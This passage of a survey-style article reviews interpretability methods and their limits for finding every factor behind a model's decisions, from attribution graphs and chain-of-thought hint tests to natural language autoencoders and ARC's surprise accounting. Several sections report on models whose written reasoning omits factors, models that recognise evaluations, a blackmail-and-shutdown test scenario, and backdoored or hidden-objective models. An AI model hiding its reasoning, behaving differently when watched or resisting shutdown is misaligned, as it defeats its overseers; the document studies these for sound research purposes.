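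In one of the successes, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses the intermediate step.

The method can now be used on models other than Anthropic's. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier public tools. They repeat the warnings about attention and errors.

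### The proxy problem

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original may reach the same output in another way. Experiments on the original can confirm a step that appears in the graph, as with Texas. But if the original uses a mechanism that the replacement lacks, the graph has no node for it, so researchers don't know to test for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

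Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original model's, and might behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They also give an example of a mechanism that their preferred design, the cross-layer transcoder, may hide. When each layer had its own transcoder, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, so its graph is easier to read but does not show the reinforcement. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

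The researchers made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about which features matter, but these results cover only features that the transcoder has learned.

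### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without a replacement model, the usual tests may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

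There are many formulas for XOR, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The median number of circuit readings that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not generally bring it down to one.

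A circuit that works on its own is like a sufficient reason for a decision, in that there may be many and each can omit parts that the network also uses. But these explanations differ only in their internal steps. Every correct formula for XOR uses both inputs, and every correct way of computing the loan score uses I, R, P and T. Having many possible explanations therefore makes it hard to list the *internal* quantities that a model takes into account, but it does not prevent a complete list of inputs.

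One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. This is a good defence of circuits as tools, but an auditor looking for hidden factors needs to know what the chosen circuit omits. Another reply is that the problem might disappear in large models trained on varied data. The researchers accept that this is possible but argue that it needs to be demonstrated. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

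### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers choose an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. They run the network and the algorithm on one input, replace an intermediate value in each with the corresponding value from a second input, and check whether their outputs still match. The share of tests in which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

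Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm for the task perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no layer loses information about the input
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps
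- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why such a map can exist. Since the activations identify the input, the map can use them to look up the input, as in a table. After a swap, it can return whatever activations produce the output that the algorithm requires.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. The researchers used a complicated map to reach 100% accuracy on GPT-2 Small's names task with Pythia models whose weights were still random. An untrained network has not learned to choose between names, so the map must have supplied most of the apparent mechanism.

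The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this as plausible because later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. It also states that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not apply to linear maps, and their linear maps matched the names algorithm well only after the model had learned the task. But a linear map would miss any factor that the network stores non-linearly.

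Linear maps can also make a network appear to have mechanisms it lacks. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds a neuron that carries the gender of a sentence's subject to a network that never uses gender, without changing the network's outputs. A linear map can connect this neuron to the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Swapping gender then changes the verb, as if the network used gender.

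Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and that their theorem does not guarantee anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Testing maps on new inputs is therefore sensible but not enough, since their experiments already measured accuracy on held-out examples. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match does not show where the network stores each variable.

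### Benchmarks with known circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced in 2025, is a common way to compare methods for finding circuits. Nobody has a list of the true parts for ordinary language models, so MIB compares methods on these models by how well their small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. By that standard, the smaller names circuit would score better than the larger one, because it has fewer heads and matches the model more closely, even though it omits the backup heads.

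Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to use a circuit they designed, then counting how many of the circuit's parts a method finds. This directly measures what the method misses, but the result may not carry over to networks that learned their own circuits. Given Méloux and colleagues' results on XOR networks, researchers may also need to check whether the trained network contains other circuits that work equally well.

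### Splitting up all the weights

*Parameter decomposition* starts from a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into components that add up to the originals, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few components. Ameisen and colleagues mention an early version, which had shown initial success in small-scale settings, as a promising alternative to learned dictionaries.

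If the components add up exactly to the model's weights, every weight is assigned to a component, which is an advantage for finding dormant factors. An SAE trained only on daytime loan applications would have no examples in which the PT clause is active, but an exact decomposition would still have to assign the clause's weight of −3 to some component.

The guarantee covers the weights but not anyone's description of them. The loan model's weights for I, R and PT are (2, 1, −3), and two possible splits are:

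- (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −3)
- (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −3).

Both add up exactly. In the second, one component contains both the repayment record and the PT clause. That component would behave as if it used only the repayment record on all but one application in 10,000, so an auditor might label it that way. A preference for few active components would not reliably separate the two terms, because the clause is rarely active.

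The first split is more helpful because an auditor could notice a component with a large weight that was inactive on every test application. The auditor would still have to work out which inputs activate it. That is easy with a three-term formula, but in a large network the component might be a set of numbers spread over many layers.

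## Explanations in words

An attribution score, a dictionary feature or a component of the weights means little to an auditor until someone puts it into words. Some explanations are in words from the start. They aren't limited by vocabulary, because English can express every factor in the loan model, including that the postcode counts only at night. But a fluent explanation can still leave out a factor, and it has no remainder or error node to show that something is missing.

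### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Their answers can also depend on computation that this text leaves out, because a model computes in its activations while it produces each token and doesn't have to write down the results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) demonstrates this with filler tokens, which have no content but give a model more room to compute. Adding them raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task from 45.8% to 57.0%, and the extra computation appears nowhere in the text.

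To measure what written reasoning omits, researchers plant a factor and look for it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as a factor in the new answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

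Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, and 10,276 of their answers switched to the hinted option. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These figures depend on how the text is judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, looked for reasoning that relied on the hint. A second procedure accepted any text that matched certain phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

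| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags give it as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

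Young's test used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgement than the earlier test, so the new rates are not evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who read the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

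Models that work as agents also pick up cues from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue to the user's views. The cue was either in the user's message or in a tool result, and it either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

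All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning disclosed less about cues in the user's message.

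These rates concern only factors that the researchers chose in advance. A model that acknowledged every planted hint could still take other things into account without mentioning them.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They argue that a short text has to compress a computation spread over many parts of a network, so an omission may only mean that the text is incomplete. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. They then used other tests to check whether those texts mattered.

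When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also sampled 128 responses per question to see whether the hint would eventually come up. If n of the responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k random picks mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

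where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, one model approached 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in data tags or in black squares marking an option, extra samples made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the model often uses the hint but lacks room to mention it. However, a reader usually sees only one response. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time, but a single response would omit it 87% of the time.

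Their strongest evidence comes from mixing inputs and reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it, and let c and c_h now be the reasoning the model writes in each case. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the original question together with reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint therefore changed the answer partly through the reasoning, which was not just a justification added afterwards.

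A model's written reasoning can contribute to its decision, so it is not worthless, but that does not help a reader who wants to know every factor. The text behaves like a leaky concept score, which passes on information that its name does not reveal. For example, a language model that treats night-time applications from flagged postcodes as risky might write "this applicant's income looks unstable" and refuse the loan. That sentence would contribute to the refusal without mentioning the postcode or the hour.

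Zaman and Srivastava also discuss the limits of this evidence. Only 36% of the texts that their automatic judge marked as mentioning a hint actually mentioned one, and the judge found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the ellipsis test on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion. Their sampling measure also cannot distinguish a text that compresses the model's reasoning from one that describes only one of several routes to the answer.

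### How a natural language autoencoder works

A chain of thought contains only what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for putting the activations themselves into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but it uses a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature values.

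It has two parts, both adapted from the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only z and produces an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn higher rewards.

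The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the verbaliser produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and summarises what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since they are one model's guesses about another.

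The verbaliser could also copy out the passage instead of describing the activation, which would let the reconstructor recompute the activation from the text. Descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer, so the verbaliser cannot copy a whole passage, though it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance may include details that did not fit into the text and information that is hard to put into words. As with sparse dictionaries, it could also include thousands of strong but rare factors.

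The variance that an NLA explains need not correspond to anything in the text either. Given the phrase "Korean historical records", a reconstructor can fill in whatever usually accompanies that topic, and its correct guesses count as recovered information. The warm start typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance before any training on reconstruction.

A high score does not show that the sentences are true. Suppose a verbaliser for the loan model wrote "the applicant works shifts" whenever P and T were both 1. The reconstructor would learn that this sentence meant P and T were both 1 and rebuild the activation perfectly, even though the model has no information about anyone's job. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an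 activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one published NLA by using its own reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor picked the activation's own description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with guessing. The test also treats the verbaliser's original description as true, although it may contain errors.

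Private code words like "works shifts" seem uncommon so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained. The drop would probably have been larger if the exact wording carried a secret code.

Better reconstruction can even make descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions of an NLA on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. At first, the descriptions revealed more and more about how the model solved maths problems and when the author of a passage had lived. Scores on both later fell, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

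### Invented details and other limits

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, one description claimed that a passage about Korean history mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

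Readers can easily find these errors by comparing a description with the original text, but they can't use that text to check claims about what the model suspected or intended. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate statements near the end of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which makes them harder to refute but less complete.

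Each standard NLA reads a single layer, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. In a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective, NLAs reading a layer just before the middle produced terms related to the objective, but NLAs reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing also found that their NLA revealed some secret words more reliably from earlier layers than from the one it was trained on. Feeding it 28 layers at once helped, but the training still rewarded it for reconstructing only one.

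Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They do not know how common this is.

Compute also limits coverage. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer of a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read.

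### Evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are taking a test, and may behave better as a result. The NLA researchers wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without writing that it had. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as a case of recognition if any description referred to an evaluation.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of the model's awareness of being tested in 16% of responses in a destructive coding test, although none of the responses mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The rate measured with NLAs exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed awareness in writing.

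Nobody knows what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They compared tests with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test questions to look more realistic. The measure generally changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that it might be tracking other differences between the conditions, such as artificial wording or benchmark format. The checks support a link between the measure and test-like situations, but do not establish that the model has a belief about being tested or that this belief affects its answer.

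One test showed a clear omission. In a simulated scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and also learned something it could use to blackmail him. The NLA measure found less awareness than the model had stated in writing. Sampling explains part of this gap. If 1% of a response's tokens expressed awareness, 50 random tokens would miss all of them about 60% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement did not mention awareness, and the researchers leave the reason to future work.

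An NLA that misses something the model has written in plain English can also miss something the model has not written, so the low figures on other tests are weak evidence that the model was unaware.

### Activation oracles and tests of prediction

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can use one to check a particular suspicion directly, but must already have that suspicion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can often answer by guessing the surrounding text, and that some training questions may encourage guesses because the activations do not contain the answers.

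*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help identify the factors behind ordinary behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30 attempts, so the names were a factor in the mistake.

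For many such cases, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the output of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

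In those cases, anyone with the transcript could see the cause in the prompt. Verbalisers are more useful when the information is not in the text. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age or native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the writing itself.

Several groups have tested this with models trained to give clues about a secret word without ever writing it:

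- Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered most of the words by applying an NLA to the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's.
- In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions stated the word at only 14–27% of positions, so an auditor who read a single description would probably miss it.

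Training an oracle on the model it audits can make its omissions worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected this training to produce a specialist. In the clearest case, a general oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. A simple classifier could still detect the word in the oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle but was left out of its answer. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the word.

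An oracle's answer also doesn't indicate how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating this. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. Without such a list, the best method was to ask the oracle 20 times and measure how often its answers agreed. But an oracle that consistently misses something could give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

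## What a full account of a small network takes

One demanding test of an explanation is to use it to work out how well a network performs over all its inputs, without running the network on a sample of them. If the explanation leaves out too much, the result will be wrong or too vague to be useful. Researchers have applied this test using proofs and numerical estimates, and so far only explanations of very small trained networks have passed.

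### Explanations as short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of a few numbers. They then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. These bounds cover every possible input, while a certificate about a single decision covers only inputs that share certain features.

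Anyone can prove such a bound by brute force, running the network on every input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes about 17 million runs. At the other extreme, "the accuracy is at least 0%" takes no work to prove but is useless. An explanation makes a proof between these extremes possible. Suppose the explanation is that the network puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use the weights to check that larger numbers get more attention and that the copying works, then bound how much everything else could interfere. If the proof only has to consider three numbers at a time, there are about 262,000 combinations, 64 times fewer than with brute force.

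An explanation can then be measured by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

A bound of this kind limits how often an omitted factor can cause an error. Suppose someone explains the loan model's decisions with the rule "approve if income is sufficient". The rule is correct whenever P and T are not both 1, so a short proof can guarantee that it matches at least 99.99% of decisions. The proof doesn't have to cover the remaining 0.01%, so the PT clause could stay unexplained, but the auditor would know that nothing outside the rule changes more than one decision in 10,000. The deletion tests and reconstruction scores described earlier don't provide such a limit.

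The main obstacle was that small, apparently structureless errors compound. An explanation usually describes the main pattern in a set of weights and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose 100 leftover terms each move a score up or down by one point. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 10 points, but the worst case is 100. A network that gives the right answer a lead of 50 points would almost never make a mistake, yet the proof would fail because it has to allow for the worst case.

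The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict AI systems' behaviour from their internals, supported this work but concludes from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof must cover every way in which parts of a network could interact, including those incidental to what the network does.

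### Three explanations of the same kind of network

Proofs can still expose gaps that other checks miss. One example is networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so such a network has only 14,400 possible inputs.

Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two of the matrices corresponds to combining their rearrangements. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks represent their two inputs as these matrices, multiply them and pick the rearrangement that best matches the product.

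Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets, for example by where each rearrangement sends the first object. The network combines many such classifications to identify the answer. Stander and colleagues described their networks as completely reverse-engineered.

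Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) then found structure that both accounts had missed. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* combines the two accounts with this new structure and turns the result into a compact proof. The proof ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

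Both earlier papers had experimental support, and one called its account complete. The missing structure was found only when someone tried to derive the networks' accuracy from the explanations. The newest account may also be incomplete, because more than half of the networks did not reach the 95% bound. Either those networks work differently or the proof was too loose.

### Why random testing cannot replace an account

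If a network has 14,400 possible inputs, anyone can test them all without using an explanation. Larger networks have too many inputs for that, so testers usually run a random sample. If a clause is active on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester needs about 3/p random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the clause active at least once.

| How often the clause is active | Chance that 1,000 random inputs miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
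|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999999 | 3 billion |

The second row gives the 30,000 figure already mentioned for the PT clause. A tester who sees nothing unusual in that many random applications can rule out, at 95% confidence, any visible clause that is active in at least 1 in 10,000 applications. Rarer clauses remain possible, and a system that handles a billion requests a day could trigger one of them tens of thousands of times daily.

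The result also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. If the lender began to advertise at night and night-time applications rose from one in a thousand to one in ten, the PT clause would apply to one application in a hundred. A tester relying on the old sample would not expect this, but someone who knew the formula could calculate it immediately.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total. If the conditions were not independent, and a single hidden factor triggered all three,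 the probability of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million.

### Estimates that assume no hidden structure

ARC's alternative to a proof is a *mechanistic estimate*, a best guess, deduced from a network's structure, about its average behaviour. The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains it as a ban on assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The ban also applies to the parts of a network.

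Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs, which allow about a million combinations, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs 100 random inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate corrects only the 100 outputs already seen and keeps the average of 0 for the rest, which gives about 0.0001 overall, until someone finds a reason in the weights for the pattern. The estimate can therefore be accurate only if the explanation is good, though ignoring the pattern until then looks perverse.

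A proof has to allow for the worst case, but a mechanistic estimate assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. People reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved this. In the example with 100 leftover terms, the estimate would treat the terms as unrelated, which puts their sum at about 10 points. This approach avoids the compounding errors that loosen proofs, but it also presumes there are no hidden factors. ARC accepts that any such conclusion is open to revision, and hopes to make it robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

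### Surprise accounting

To judge when the search is over, ARC uses *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much of a behaviour remains a coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation relied on a coincidence. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either output, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total is 107. One half of the circuit also computes the opposite of the other half,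 so one of them is always true, and noticing this leaves no surprise. Checking the pattern takes 23 yes/no comparisons, so the total is then 23 bits.

An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise, measured in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. There is then no reason to expect a better explanation. This is a rare attempt to define when an explanation is complete, but it applies only to one chosen behaviour, such as accuracy, and not to everything a network might do.

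### Ten parameters and 40 bits

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how hard this standard is to meet. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and identify the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads only two numbers, x and y, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. Its answer depends on the difference between its scores for the two positions, which should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. Each neuron either passes a number on or outputs zero, so the difference always has the form ax − by, where a and b are constant within each of six regions. ARC's explanation of the accuracy has these steps:

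1. Rescale the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged. This would work for any weights, so it costs 0 bits.
2. Check whether each of the 10 parameters is positive or negative, and whether each of the four connections between neurons is larger or smaller than 1. That is 14 yes/no facts, or 14 bits.
3. Deduce the six regions, and that a and b are positive in all of them. This follows from the previous step, so it costs 0 bits.
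4. In four of the regions, check which of a and b is larger. This costs 4 bits.
5. In the other two regions, check that a and b are equal to within one part in 2¹¹. Each match has a chance of about one in 2¹¹, so together they cost 22 bits.

The surprise of the explanation is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. The remaining surprise is close to zero, because the small mismatch between a and b predicts an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, which matches the observed rate. The total is therefore about 40 bits.

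ARC regards this as full understanding because training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits of optimisation, mainly to make a and b almost equal. That is a judgement, since nobody measured the optimisation directly. But the explanation is also complete in the sense used here, because its six regions cover every possible pair of numbers, so it can't miss a dormant factor.

### From 32 parameters to 432

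Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network processes more steps. The table shows ARC's progress on three networks as of January 2026. The researchers designed the hand-built versions using what they had learned.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
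| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate of its accuracy was about as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. They are less sure that they have understood this network fully.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons. One computes the largest of the numbers before the most recent one. Others compute the largest number with one position left out. When that position holds the largest number, the result is the second-largest. ARC worked out the roles of five neurons in this way, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The descriptions are also approximate, and ARC had not dealt with the errors, which grow for more complicated neurons.

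ARC calls this explanation incomplete because it does not lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It would still be a success by the standards of many circuit studies, since it identifies meaningful parts and the researchers learned enough from it to build a better network by hand. That network uses 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it, so building it does not show that the explanation is complete.

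ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically and to do it as well as random sampling does. People who took up the challenge have described what further groups of neurons do, but they relied largely on observing activations, whereas the challenge requires deducing this from the weights. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called it challenging to design mechanistic estimation methods for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

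### Matching random sampling

ARC's more practical standard is to compare mechanistic estimates with sampling. If a tester runs a network on n random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error of that average is the variance of the output divided by n. ARC conjectures, in its *matching sampling principle*, that for any network and any amount of computation, some mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

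An estimate of an average can meet this standard and still omit a rare clause. Ignoring the PT clause changes the average loan score by 0.0003 points, a squared error of 0.00000009. If half of all applicants have sufficient income and half, independently, have a good record, the variance of the scores is about 1.25, so random sampling needs about 14 million applications to get a lower expected squared error.

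The full version of the principle is stricter, because ARC requires estimates to be accurate across randomly chosen contexts. Otherwise, the advice could just state the average. Suppose each combination of postcode and time of day is a context, chosen as often as it occurs in real applications. Ignoring the PT clause then causes an error of three points in one context out of 10,000, an average squared error of 0.0009. Sampling now does better with about 1,400 applications per context. The result also depends on the question. If an auditor asks how often applicants with sufficient income are refused, an estimate that ignores the clause gives "never", when the answer is one in 10,000.

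### Untrained networks with millions of parameters

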